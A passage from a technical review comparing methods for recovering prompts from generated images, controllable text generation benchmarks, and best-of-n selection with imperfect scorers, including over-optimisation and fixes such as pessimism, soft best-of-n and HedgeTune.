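| Method | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL-Turbo | DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 |
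|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.746 | 0.726 | 0.616 | 0.635 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.800 | 0.783 | 0.761 | 0.719 |
| PRISM | 0.749 | 0.776 | 0.741 | 0.767 |

PRISM's scores are more consistent across generators, but CLIP Interrogator still scored higher on three of the four. CLIP Interrogator had an advantage because the targets came from Stable Diffusion, the generator its developer built it for. However, DALL-E 2's safety filter rejected 17% of CLIP Interrogator's prompts and only 2% of PRISM's, and PRISM's prompts are much closer to ordinary English.

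### CLIP similarity as a stand-in for the picture

Like PEZ and VGD, CLIP Interrogator and ARPO rely on the assumption that a prompt with a high CLIP score will produce a similar picture. Williams and colleagues tested this assumption. They took 100 prompts written for Stable Diffusion, generated ten pictures from each, and used each of seven methods to recover a prompt from every picture. They then generated two new pictures from every recovered prompt and compared them with pictures from the original prompt.

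The measures FID and KID compare two sets of pictures using features from an image-recognition network, and lower values mean more similar sets. FID is high for small sets even when they match, so the original prompt's own result is the reference point:

| Source of the prompt | FID | KID | Similarity to the original text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 209.8 | −0.001 | – |
| PRISM | 262.0 | 0.039 | 0.440 |
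| BLIP-2 caption | 270.1 | 0.049 | 0.397 |
| PEZ | 280.4 | 0.048 | 0.346 |

Every method that searched token by token for a high CLIP score scored higher than PRISM, BLIP-2 and even the original prompts, but most produced pictures less like the originals. GCG, which uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap, achieved one of the highest CLIP scores but was among the worst at reproducing the pictures. PEZ reproduced them nearly as well as the captions did, and did slightly better on KID.

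The original prompt is the right answer in this test, so a prompt with a higher CLIP score has been over-optimised. Williams and colleagues conclude that CLIP similarity between prompt and picture is a poor proxy. Three of the four researchers had also worked on PRISM, which came first, but the plain BLIP-2 captions support the same conclusion.

ARPO's results suggest that CLIP is useful for choosing among sensible phrases that a language model has written. When Ren and colleagues used all the proposed phrases instead of selecting among them by CLIP score, CLIP-I fell from 0.830 to 0.787, and a similarity measure independent of CLIP also fell. But CLIP fails when a search can try any string of tokens.

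Williams and colleagues estimate that a token search like GCG would need at least 512 pictures per step if it compared generated pictures instead. Over the 3,000 steps they allowed, that would be more than 1.5 million pictures for one prompt. A vision-language model's first attempts are already close, so a search that starts from them needs to generate and score pictures for only a few dozen prompts.

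### PromptEvolver: a genetic algorithm for prompts

Buchnick, Shamsian and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEvolver*, use a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection. Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, writes and edits the prompts:

1. **Initial population.** In a single request, Qwen3-VL writes ten prompts of about 50 words, each emphasising a different aspect of the target.
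2. **Crossover.** The program draws two prompts at random and makes the better one a parent, then finds a second parent in the same way. Qwen3-VL looks at both parents and the target, and writes a prompt that combines them.
3. **Mutation.** With a probability of 0.1, Qwen3-VL makes one to three corrections or additions to the new prompt.
4. **Fitness.** The generator, FLUX.2-klein, makes three pictures from the new prompt, and the program measures their similarity to the target.
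5. **Selection.** After ten new prompts, the program keeps the best ten of the old and new ones together.

Steps 2 to 5 run five times, so the search tries 60 prompts and generates up to 180 pictures. The fitness of a prompt $p$ is the mean similarity $s$ between the target $I$ and the $K = 3$ pictures $\hat I_k$:

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(I, \hat I_k)$$

In crossover, Qwen3-VL keeps the details that both parent prompts share and checks the rest against the target image. If one parent describes a black dog beside a red bench and the other a brown dog beside a red bench, the new prompt keeps the red bench and takes the dog's colour from the image. Each parent is the better of two randomly drawn prompts, which favours good prompts without excluding most of the others. If the two drawn prompts are always different, the best of ten is chosen 20% of the time and the worst is never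 chosen.

In one of Buchnick and colleagues' examples, the first prompt for a photo of a skip lorry included the company's name, and the final one added the number plate and the recycling logos. But selection can only keep details that some prompt mentions. In another photo, a man wears his bow tie undone, but no prompt in the search mentioned this, and the final picture showed it tied.

Buchnick and colleagues compared PromptEvolver with older methods and with Qwen3-VL alone on 100 pictures from each of five collections. The figures are CLIP similarities between the target and the regenerated picture:

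| Method | COCO | Lexica | Celeb-A | Flickr8K | LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| VGD | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| CLIP Interrogator | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL alone | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| PromptEvolver, CLIP as fitness | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

PromptEvolver scores highest everywhere in the table, but its advantage over Qwen3-VL alone depends on the measure. Versions of PromptEvolver that used BLIP or DreamSim, a similarity measure designed to match human judgment, as the fitness score had a CLIP similarity of 0.79 on COCO, the same as Qwen3-VL alone. The version that used CLIP scored 0.01 lower on DreamSim than Qwen3-VL alone in all five collections. Some of the improvement in the table is therefore specific to CLIP.

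The improvement also shrinks or disappears in other set-ups. With the older Qwen2.5-VL, CLIP similarity rose only from 0.81 to 0.82 on COCO and fell from 0.80 to 0.79 on Lexica. PromptEvolver and Qwen3-VL alone both scored 0.77 on COCO when Buchnick and colleagues gave the finished prompts to a different generator, SD3.5-Turbo.

In 956 comparisons, 94 volunteers judged PromptEvolver's picture closer to the target 521 times, or 54.5%. This small advantage is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003), but much of it comes from Lexica's AI-generated art, where PromptEvolver won 62.9% of comparisons. Without Lexica, the share is 52.3%, which could easily be due to chance. On Celeb-A's portraits, PromptEvolver won only 43.8% of comparisons against Qwen3-VL alone. Buchnick and colleagues suggest that a single description already captures a portrait well.

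### The cost of generating pictures during the search

| Method | What the scorer compares with the target | Pictures generated | Time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP Interrogator | Text | None | 41 s |
| ARPO | Text | One per round | – |
| PRISM | A generated picture | One per prompt, plus any for the second rating | 914 s |
| PromptEvolver | Three generated pictures | Up to 180 | 381 s |

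The times for CLIP Interrogator and PRISM come from a test by He and colleagues on sets of pictures of one object, where PRISM tried 40 prompts. PromptEvolver's time comes from a different test, so the times are only roughly comparable. VGD took 15 seconds in its own test. ARPO with GPT-4V cost less than a dollar per picture, and a more elaborate version cost about four dollars with little improvement.

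Generating pictures also makes the scores noisy, since the same prompt produces a different picture each time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 prompts all have a true similarity of 0.78, and that scores for single pictures have a standard deviation of 0.03. The average score of three pictures then has a standard deviation of about 0.017, and the highest of the 60 averages will typically be about 0.82 by chance.

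PromptEvolver stores each prompt's first score and reuses it, so a prompt that scored well by luck can survive every round. PRISM reduces this problem by rating its best prompts again. The same luck affects the results for Qwen3-VL on its own, because they also come from choosing among 60 prompts.

### How good is a plain vision-language model?

In Buchnick and colleagues' comparison, Qwen3-VL alone clearly beats all the older methods on BLIP and DreamSim in every collection. They say it also matches or beats those methods on CLIP similarity, which the older methods try to maximise, but in their table CLIP Interrogator has higher CLIP similarity on Lexica, Celeb-A and Flickr8K, and VGD is slightly ahead on Celeb-A.

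Calling this Qwen3-VL "alone" also understates the search involved. Qwen3-VL wrote 60 prompts, the generator made three pictures from each, and the program used an image scorer to choose the prompt with the best pictures. This best-of-60 search takes far more computation than asking for one description.

Another problem is that the older methods used other image generators, and the choice of generator affects the score. When Buchnick and colleagues switched from FLUX.2-klein to SDXL-Turbo, the score for Qwen3-VL alone rose from 0.64 to 0.68 on Celeb-A but fell from 0.79 to 0.75 on LAION. Differences of a few hundredths between methods may therefore come from the generator. With SDXL-Turbo, Qwen3-VL alone would have matched or beaten CLIP Interrogator on all five collections, so the cases where it scored lower may also be due to the generator. The lead of 0.09 or more on LAION is harder to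 explain this way.

Ren and colleagues' comparison avoids both problems. Every method used Stable Diffusion 1.5, and GPT-4V wrote only one description per picture. GPT-4V scored 0.781 on CLIP-I, above PEZ (0.720) and PH2P (0.763) but below CLIP Interrogator (0.806). So a single description from a good vision-language model beats these gradient searches, but it doesn't necessarily beat a caption with well-chosen keywords.

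### PROVE: checking one claim at a time

A single CLIP score for a long prompt can hide a false detail among true ones. Mallick, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *PROVE*, therefore use CLIP to check each claim separately, against the part of the picture it describes:

1. A vision-language model captions the picture and lists the visible objects. An object detector then draws a box around each one.
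2. The vision-language model describes the contents of each box, and a simple program splits the description into separate claims.
3. CLIP compares each claim with the contents of the box, and the program drops claims that fit poorly.
4. The program works out counts and positions from the boxes and joins everything into one prompt.

Let $x$ be the part of the picture in the box, $\ell$ the object's name and $c$ the claim, worded so that it includes the object. The program keeps the claim if

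$$\cos(x, c) \;\ge\; \cos(x, \ell) - 0.03$$

As an invented example, suppose "dog" has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with its box. The threshold is then 0.24, so "dog with a wet coat" at 0.25 is kept and "dog wearing a hat" at 0.21 is dropped. If no claim about an object passes, the prompt only names the object.

Mallick and colleagues allow this margin because CLIP scores depend mainly on the object's name, and extra detail tends to lower them even when it is true. But the margin lets weak claims through. At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, a drop of 0.03 makes a text about 20 times less likely to be the match. One published prompt, for a dog standing in a lake, contains the "verified" phrases "no text, abstract form, no specific shape, no condition details".

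Taking counts and positions from the boxes avoids CLIP's weakness with numbers and word order but relies on the detector. One bedroom prompt mentions a ceiling fan and then says that the room contains "two fans".

To measure the results, Mallick and colleagues used DINO, the similarity of features from a network trained on images without text, and LPIPS, a learned measure of visual difference. Higher is better for DINO and lower for LPIPS. The table compares PROVE with a vision-language model that simply described the picture, using 100 pictures per collection and two generators:

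| Pictures and generator | DINO, PROVE | DINO, plain model | LPIPS, PROVE | LPIPS, plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, FLUX.1 | 0.660 | 0.578 | 0.647 | 0.660 |
| COCO, SD 3.5 | 0.615 | 0.597 | 0.664 | 0.679 |
| Flickr30K, FLUX.1 | 0.610 | 0.573 | 0.635 | 0.657 |
| Flickr30K, SD 3.5 | 0.593 | 0.587 | 0.664 | 0.679 |
| Lexica, FLUX.1 | 0.741 | 0.621 | 0.560 | 0.598 |
| Lexica, SD 3.5 | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.612 | 0.607 |

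PROVE beat all seven alternatives on both sets of photographs. On Lexica, it did slightly worse than the plain model on both measures with SD 3.5, and with FLUX.1 it was level with PromptMiner, which uses reinforcement learning. PROVE achieved these results without using generated pictures during its search.

It is less clear that the checking improves the pictures. In the published examples, the plain model's prompts are one sentence each and PROVE's are several times as long. The extra detail alone may explain the improvement. Testing the same long descriptions without the check would separate the two effects.

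The comparison also adds evidence about plain models, since all the methods used the same generators. On COCO with FLUX.1, the plain model's DINO score was 0.578, higher than CLIP Interrogator's 0.520 and VGD's 0.357.

### What no prompt can recover

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion makes a picture $G(p, z)$ from a prompt $p$ and random starting noise $z$. In *Dual Inversion for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the same prompt with different random seeds, which set the starting noise. The pictures differed in layout and detail, and their similarity to the target varied considerably.

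The experiment shows that $G(p, z)$ varies with $z$, so a prompt only determines which pictures are likely. Even the original prompt will usually produce a different picture, so a recovered prompt should be judged against how close the original prompt's own pictures come to the target, not against a similarity of 1. Williams and colleagues used this standard when they measured the original prompts' FID.

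Liu and colleagues' method, Dualin, recovers the noise too. It first writes a prompt by combining a vision-language model's description with style keywords chosen by CLIP, much as CLIP Interrogator does, and keeps the candidate with the highest CLIP score. It then runs the generator's denoising steps backwards from the target picture, without a prompt, to estimate the starting noise. The results on AI-generated pictures, where SSIM measures how well the image structure matches, were:

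| Version | CLIP-I | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.807 | 0.452 | 0.334 |
| Noise only | 0.739 | 0.263 | 0.680 |
| Both | 0.928 | 0.371 | 0.643 |

The noise makes a large difference, but it comes from the target picture and contains much of that picture's layout. By LPIPS and SSIM, the noise alone reproduces the picture better than the noise and prompt together. (The paper's text gives 0.263 as the CLIP-I score for noise alone, but its table lists that number as the LPIPS value.) For a 512-by-512-pixel picture, Stable Diffusion 1.5's noise consists of 16,384 numbers, which hold far more information than a short prompt can.

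Dualin's 0.928 is therefore not evidence of a better prompt. VGD scored 0.806 on the same collection, nearly the same as Dualin without the noise. Recovering the noise also requires the generator's weights, and people cannot read the noise or use it with an unrelated generator. But keeping the noise preserves the layout, which is useful for editing. In one example, changing the prompt turned a corgi into a pig in the same pose.

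### The same loop for task prompts

The loop of proposing, scoring and revising can also make a model better at a task, such as classifying pictures with CLIP. CLIP can do this without further training. A program puts each category's name into a template such as "a photo of a {}" and picks the category whose text best matches the picture. The wording of the template affects the accuracy.

In *GLOV*, Mirza, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a language model to search for better prompts. The model proposes prompts based on a description of the task, and the program measures the accuracy of each one. The best and worst prompts then go back to the model with their accuracies, much as MILS returns captions ranked by their scores. An earlier version of the paper, *GLOV* (2024), lists some of the resulting prompts, including a template for everyday objects that begins "A well-lit, high-quality image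 of a {} in its natural environment".

GLOV also steers the language model by changing its hidden states. It takes the difference between the hidden states for good and bad prompts and adds it to a middle layer while the model writes the next proposals. This needs no gradients but requires access to the hidden states.

Mirza and colleagues report that GLOV improved object recognition by up to 15.0% for models like CLIP and up to 57.5% for vision-language models that generate text. Accuracy is a more direct score than CLIP similarity because it measures the result the user wants. However, a prompt may still suit the pictures used in the search and do less well on new ones.

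GLOV's prompts also reduced the success rate of attacks on vision-language models by up to 60.7%, although people can use similar searches to look for prompts that defeat safeguards.

### Editing, auditing and prompt theft

ARPO's prompts, like VGD's, are easy to edit. Each is a list of short phrases, which a language model can sort into content and style. Ren and colleagues changed "landscape" to "cityscape" to get a new subject in the same style, and "digital painting" to "ink painting" to get the same subject in a new style. They also combined the content phrases from one picture with the style phrases from another.

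Readable prompts may be less useful for auditing, which means finding out what a generator associates with certain words. A vision-language model describes a picture as a person might, and this can miss the generator's peculiarities. Williams and colleagues found that GCG used the token "criticalrole" for a picture of a goblin. *Critical Role* is a web series about Dungeons & Dragons, and the token seems to stand for a family of fantasy creatures. Williams and colleagues suggest that such searches could reveal which backgrounds or ethnicities a generator associates with a prompt. But a search that uses only CLIP finds CLIP's associations, so an auditor would still have to generate pictures to check whether the generator has the same ones.

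The same methods let people copy prompts that others want to keep secret. Some artists refuse to share their prompts, and online marketplaces sell prompts. For this reason, Mallick and colleagues describe PROVE as an attack. A thief usually can't reproduce the exact picture because they don't have the starting noise, but this does little to protect sellers, whose customers are also paying for a way to make similar pictures.

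Recovered prompts match the originals only loosely in wording. On Lexica with FLUX.1, the text similarity between PROVE's prompts and the originals was 0.470, where 1 means identical. The plain vision-language model did nearly as well, at 0.466.

Altering the picture before publishing it does not help much. Mallick and colleagues tested four defences on COCO photographs with FLUX.1:

| Defence | DINO after recovery |
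|---|---|
| None | 0.660 |
| Changes designed to mislead CLIP | 0.654 |
| Shifting small patches of the picture | 0.635 |
| Random noise | 0.632 |
| Text watermark across the picture | 0.566 |

Misleading CLIP has almost no effect on PROVE because it uses CLIP only to filter claims that other models write. The watermark works best, but anyone looking at the picture can see it. PROVE deliberately leaves artists' names out of its prompts, which makes it harder to imitate someone by name, but a user who knows the artist can add the name.

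## Independent tests, gamed scores and comparison with plain instructions

Most of the results above come from the researchers who developed each method, and each group chose its own prompts and classifiers. Lorandi and Belz instead ran twelve systems under the same conditions.

### Twelve systems on the same prompts

Lorandi and Belz searched an archive of computational linguistics papers in September 2023. They found 44 papers with methods for controlling sentiment, topic or keywords, but only ten had both code and trained models available. They dropped two whose topics didn't match the others'. They added two systems that many papers use for comparison, and two models that follow written instructions, Falcon 40B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat.

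Each system continued 7,231 openings, which came from PPLM's own prompts, web pages, short stories and captions. Lorandi and Belz repeated every run with three random seeds and averaged the verdicts of three classifiers. Guessing would score 50% for sentiment and 25% for topic:

| System | How it steers | Sentiment | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Vectors trained in advance | 92.6% | 84.3% |
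| DisCup | Soft prompts trained in advance | 91.5% | – |
| GeDi | Contrast between two classes | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama 2 | Written instruction | 90.7% | 55.6% |
| Falcon | Written instruction | 79.8% | 45.9% |
| PPLM | Gradients | 73.8% | 72.1% |
| BOLT | Gradients that adjust the logits | 63.6% | – |
| CAT-PAW | Varying control strength | 61.1% | 62.0% |
| DExperts | Expert and anti-expert | 50.4% | – |
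| CTRL | Control codes learned in training | – | 40.6% |

GeDi did best among the systems that use an outside scorer during generation. Prior CTG and DisCup do most of their computation during training, so they generate text faster. They took about 0.35 and 0.5 seconds for sentiment, compared with 2.8 for GeDi and 14.7 for CAT-PAW. These times are only roughly comparable because the length limits ranged from 20 tokens for DisCup to 100 for GeDi.

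The topic scores may not be comparable either. GeDi and the prompted models had to write about world news, sport, business, and science and technology. For PPLM and CAT-PAW, the published settings list only science and technology, the topic on which all the systems did best, so the scores for these two methods may overstate how well they would do on all four topics.

### Two systems that probably weren't steering

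Liu and colleagues reported that DExperts produced the intended sentiment about 95% of the time on neutral web openings. In Lorandi and Belz's test, it scored 50.5% on those openings. They don't explain the difference, but their appendix lists the control strength for DExperts as 0, a setting at which the expert and anti-expert have no effect. Liu and colleagues used 3.2.

The scores fit this explanation. If unsteered GPT-2 writes positive text 60% of the time, it succeeds 60% of the time when the target is positive and 40% when it is negative, an average of 50%. The average is the same for any other share of positive text. DExperts scored between 50.3% and 50.5% on all three classifiers.

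This isn't proof, because the appendix may contain mistakes. For example, it lists more updates per token for PPLM's topic control than for its sentiment control, although topic control ran three times as fast. Still, the 50.4% figure is poor evidence against DExperts.

Multi CTG, a system for controlling sentiment and topic together, got the sentiment right 50.1% of the time, the topic 24.9% and both 12.5%. Random guessing among two sentiments and four topics would give 50%, 25% and 12.5%, so its controls may not have been working either.

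Lorandi and Belz could compare eight of their results with the original papers:

| System and attribute | Original paper | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG, sentiment | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| Prior CTG, topic | 97.8% | 89.7% |
| DisCup, sentiment | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| DExperts, sentiment | 95.4% | 50.5% |
| BOLT, sentiment | 80.1% | 64.9% |
| PPLM, sentiment | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW, sentiment | 52.1% | 65.2% |
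| CAT-PAW, topic | 49.1% | 76.5% |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.31, which Lorandi and Belz take as a sign that published claims may badly misrepresent these systems. Without DExperts, however, the correlation rises to about 0.74. The original papers then seem to be a fair guide to which systems work well, although three of their seven remaining figures were at least eight points too high.

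### Rankings that depend on the measure

For sentiment, two of the three classifiers ranked GeDi first. The third, which came from Prior CTG's developers and was the least accurate on labelled reviews, ranked it behind Prior CTG, Llama 2 and DisCup. If a majority vote of the three classifiers decides each text's label, GeDi moves from third place to first, with 97.4%.

Lorandi and Belz prefer the average to a majority vote because the third classifier agrees least with the other two, and they would usually outvote it. However, averaging gives a weaker classifier as much influence as the others. For topics, the choice of classifier matters even more for PPLM, which scored 65.9% with one classifier and 81.9% with another.

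Fluency rankings are even less stable. For sentiment, Falcon's text looks far worse than GeDi's by perplexity, at 1,911 compared with 99. But it scores better on SLOR, which corrects for rare words, at 12.7 compared with GeDi's 11.6. Lorandi and Belz attribute such reversals to fluent but unusual text, which perplexity penalises.

Averaging may also play a part. If nine texts have a perplexity of 20 and one has 20,000, the average is 2,018, so a very high average may come from a few broken outputs in an otherwise fluent set. SLOR uses logarithms, so one strange text affects it much less. The median perplexity would help show whether most of the outputs were fluent.

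### Does steering still beat an instruction?

In Lorandi and Belz's sentiment results, Llama 2 with a plain instruction beat four of the seven specialised systems and came within two points of the best. These results don't support their conclusion that specialised systems "consistently" outperform general-purpose models. However, Llama 2 needed about 138 gigabytes of memory, compared with 9 for GeDi.

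The researchers also tested instructions with two worked examples, which lowered Llama 2's sentiment score to 82.1%. The examples were poor. In the test on web openings, the "positive" example was a neutral sentence about tectonic activity on the Moon. In the published template for stories, the new opening appears in the first example and an example's opening appears in the final request. If the researchers used the template as printed, they asked the model to continue the wrong story.

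The instruction for topics was also unclear. It asked for text with a "World" topic, the classifiers' label for international news, but a model could easily interpret it differently. World and business had the lowest topic scores overall.

Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, reached the opposite conclusion using human ratings. They tested FUDGE and NeuroLogic, a method that scores each candidate word by generating its most likely continuation. Three annotators rated each text from 1 to 10. With Mistral 7B Instruct, a small model that follows instructions, the average ratings were:

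| Method | Not toxic | Positive | World news | Exciting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.53 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 6.97 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 | 7.03 |
| Human writer | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.44 |

Instructions did about as well as the human writer, who was one of the researchers. The test was small, with 50 openings for each task except world news, which had 20. However, the best instruction also beat every steering method on the toxicity and sentiment tasks with Falcon and MPT, two other model families. Steering had less effect than an instruction and didn't make the text noticeably more fluent.

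These ratings don't rule out that selecting among varied drafts could work. Ashok and Póczos reranked the results of a beam search, whose candidates often resemble one another, and didn't report a test that combined an instruction with a scorer. A user can combine the two by writing an instruction, generating several drafts and selecting the best one.

The prompted models in both studies are from 2023, so their scores probably understate what instructions can achieve with current models. Even then, instructions handled common attributes such as sentiment and toxicity well. Other requirements were harder:

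- **Exact length.** Ashok and Póczos found that Mistral wrote between one and ten words 78% of the time when asked, but exactly five words only 12% of the time. NeuroLogic did worse, at 8% and 3%. It did better at writing exactly two sentences (100% compared with 92%).
- **Required words.** When Lorandi and Belz asked for four keywords, Llama 2 included at least one in 90% of texts and all four in only 28%. BOLT did no better, at 27%, but C BART, a system trained to insert keywords, included all four every time.
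- **Irony.** Ashok and Póczos's annotators rated short stories written from an instruction at 7.65 for irony, compared with 7.91 for the human writer. FUDGE and NeuroLogic were too slow to test.
- **Exact intensity.** In Zhang and colleagues' test of a newer model, contrasting two prompts changed intensity about twice as much per step as a written number did.

Ashok and Póczos also tested grammatical requirements, but those results look like a measurement error. Every method scored 0% on writing exactly one noun or exactly two verbs, and 100% on avoiding pronouns. A program that always counted zero words of each kind would produce these scores.

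Controlling two attributes at once seems to lower accuracy less with plain instructions than with some steering methods. When Lorandi and Belz asked Llama 2 for both a sentiment and a topic, it satisfied both only 48.4% of the time. But compared with controlling one attribute at a time, its sentiment score fell only from 89.1% to 87.6% and its topic score from 56.0% to 55.7%, by majority verdict, so most failures came from topics it already handled poorly. Prior CTG's topic score fell from 82.7% to 64.9%, although it still had the highest joint success, at 53.9%.

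Steering is also harder for styles with few labelled examples, because most scorers need training data. Ashok and Póczos create this data by having the base model complete the intended prompts and a language model label the completions according to a written description, such as "understandable by a 5-year-old". A scorer trained on these labelled completions also learns from the kind of text it will have to judge. But a language model that can label a style may also be able to write in that style when asked.

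### Text that satisfies the scorer but not the reader

A scorer makes mistakes, and a search for the highest rating tends to find them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. In best-of-n, the scorer has often overrated the winning draft. Further selection can raise the rating while making the text worse, which is called over-optimisation.

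Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scorer ranks drafts correctly except for the 5% it rates highest, which are worthless texts that fool it. The quality of every other draft equals the share of drafts that it outranks. Best-of-n then gives:

| Drafts | Average rank by the scorer | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

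The first few drafts help because the scorer rates most texts correctly. With 50 drafts, at least one is very likely to be a worthless text from the scorer's top 5%, and best-of-n returns it. The scorer's ratings of the returned texts still rise steadily as drafts are added.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a limit on how far best-of-n can fall short of a better way of choosing text. Leaving out constants, the limit is

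$$\frac{R\,C \ln(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

Here $R$ is the highest possible rating and $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's typical error on the base model's drafts. $C$ measures how rarely the base model writes the desired text. If the aim is to sample from the 5% of drafts that have an attribute, $C$ is 20.

The first term falls as $n$ grows because more drafts make a good one more likely. The second term rises because best-of-n can make a text up to $n$ times as likely as under the base model. Texts that the scorer badly overrates may be too rare to affect its average error, but selection can make them common.

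Huang and colleagues tested this on school mathematics problems, where the true quality of an answer is easy to check. A small model called Phi-3-Mini generated the answers, and reward models of different sizes chose among 8,192 drafts. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with Phi-3-Mini alone. The last column is for their own method, InferenceTimePessimism:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n | Pessimism |
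|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the smallest reward model, accuracy rose at first as the number of drafts increased, but eventually fell below that of unselected answers. With the two largest, selecting from 8,192 drafts still improved accuracy a great deal. The number of drafts that is safe to use therefore depends on the quality of the scorer.

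### Limiting how hard the scorer pushes

InferenceTimePessimism doesn't always take the highest-rated draft. It aims to sample texts with probability

$$q(x) = p(x)\,\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{r(x) - c}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r$ is the rating, $\beta$ sets the degree of caution and $c$ is chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Drafts rated below $c$ are never chosen. Above $c$, a text's weight rises in proportion to its rating, so a few extreme ratings can't take over completely. For a fixed $\beta$, Huang and colleagues prove that the method's guarantee still holds however many drafts it generates.

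The comparison in the table favours this method, because the researchers used the best value of $\beta$ but didn't tune the number of drafts for best-of-n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that in the earlier experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly either produced better output or needed fewer drafts. Block worked on both papers.

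Sriraman and Block also question the theory behind Huang and colleagues' criticism. It measures the scorer's error in rating points, but multiplying every rating by ten changes that error without changing which draft wins. Sriraman and Block instead measure error by how often the scorer picks the wrong one of two ordinary drafts, and success by how often the chosen text beats a random draft. Under these definitions, best-of-$n$ is optimal with the right number of drafts. It can still over-optimise when $n$ is too large, so they propose a variant whose guarantee doesn't weaken as $n$ grows.

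Finding the right number requires some information about true quality. Khalaf and colleagues's method, HedgeTune, uses a set of drafts rated by both the scorer and a more trusted judge, such as a stronger model. It converts the scorer's ratings to ranks $u$ between 0 and 1 and finds the $n$ at which one more draft stops helping:

$$\int_0^1 t(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

Here $t(u)$ is the true quality of drafts at rank $u$. In the invented example, the solution is about 3.9, which rounds to four drafts. The trusted judge is needed only for this calibration.

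HedgeTune relies on a theorem that true quality either keeps moving in one direction as $n$ grows or changes direction exactly once. The theorem is too broad as stated, because quality can change direction more than once. Suppose the only good drafts are those between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the scorer's ratings, plus the top 0.01%. The chance of returning a good draft then rises to 71% with 25 drafts, falls to 10% with 1,000 and rises again to almost 100% with 100,000.

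For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the scorer's rating increases. That condition may be common, but a user can't assume it. Checking the trusted judge's ratings at several values of $n$ is safer than relying on a single solution to the equation.

Soft best-of-n can also limit the scorer's influence. It generates $n$ drafts and chooses draft $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the draft's score, so $\lambda$ sets the control strength separately from the number of drafts. In the invented example, with very many drafts and a strength of about 4.5, the average quality is 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 from best-of-4 but far above the result of always taking the top draft.

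Khalaf and colleagues first tested soft best-of-n with an artificial scorer that was wrong only about its top-rated drafts. When these made up 5% of the drafts, soft best-of-n at its best strength gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n, starting at around 50 drafts. They then trained small scorers on preferences from a larger reward model, which stood in for true quality, and reversed a quarter of the labels in some runs. Some of these scorers led to over-optimisation, and tuning the strength or the number of drafts prevented the resulting decline in quality. If a scorer's ratings conflicted with the larger model's from the start, it was best not to use that scorer.

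### Using more than one scorer

Combining several scorers in an ensemble can help if they make different mistakes. If each of three scorers has an independent 5% chance of overrating a bad draft, all three will overrate it once in 8,000 cases. Scorers trained on the same labels are unlikely to be this independent. Khalaf and colleagues report that earlier attempts to use ensembles had varying success and required more resources.

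Using a separate scorer for evaluation can reveal over-optimisation, though it doesn't prevent it. This check revealed the problem in Mix and Match, whose edits satisfied its own classifier far more often than an external one. To make such checks easier, Ashok and Póczos included more than one labelled dataset for many attributes in their collection of tests, so researchers can train one classifier for steering and another for evaluation.

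*The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) describes an extreme case in which steering fully met a classifier's target but gave almost no control over the text. The paper studies models that generate text from a concept code, a short list of numbers meant to represent attributes such as sentiment and cuisine. Small classifiers inside each model predict the attributes from this code. To generate a review with particular attributes, a program can use gradients to adjust the code until the classifiers predict those attributes.

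The program succeeded at this, but an external evaluation of the resulting reviews gave accuracies of only 41% to 47%, compared with 42.5% for guessing. Many outputs repeated the same tokens or were off topic. A language model classified none of 20 samples as a fluent review.

The adjusted codes failed because they were unlike those the generator was trained on, lying three to seven times as far from the training codes as codes that worked. Penalising this distance raised accuracy to 57.4% with GPT-2 and 52.8% with a Llama model. Bing and Shao got better results with a simpler method, training a small network to predict the average code of real reviews with the requested attributes. This gave accuracies of 55% to 76% across four models, even for a combination of attributes absent from training.

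This experiment used gradients and classifiers inside the model, so it doesn't directly test gradient-free steering. PPLM is a closer parallel, since it also changes internal values and needs a penalty to keep the text fluent. Best-of-n can't produce this failure, because it only returns text that the base model generated without interference.
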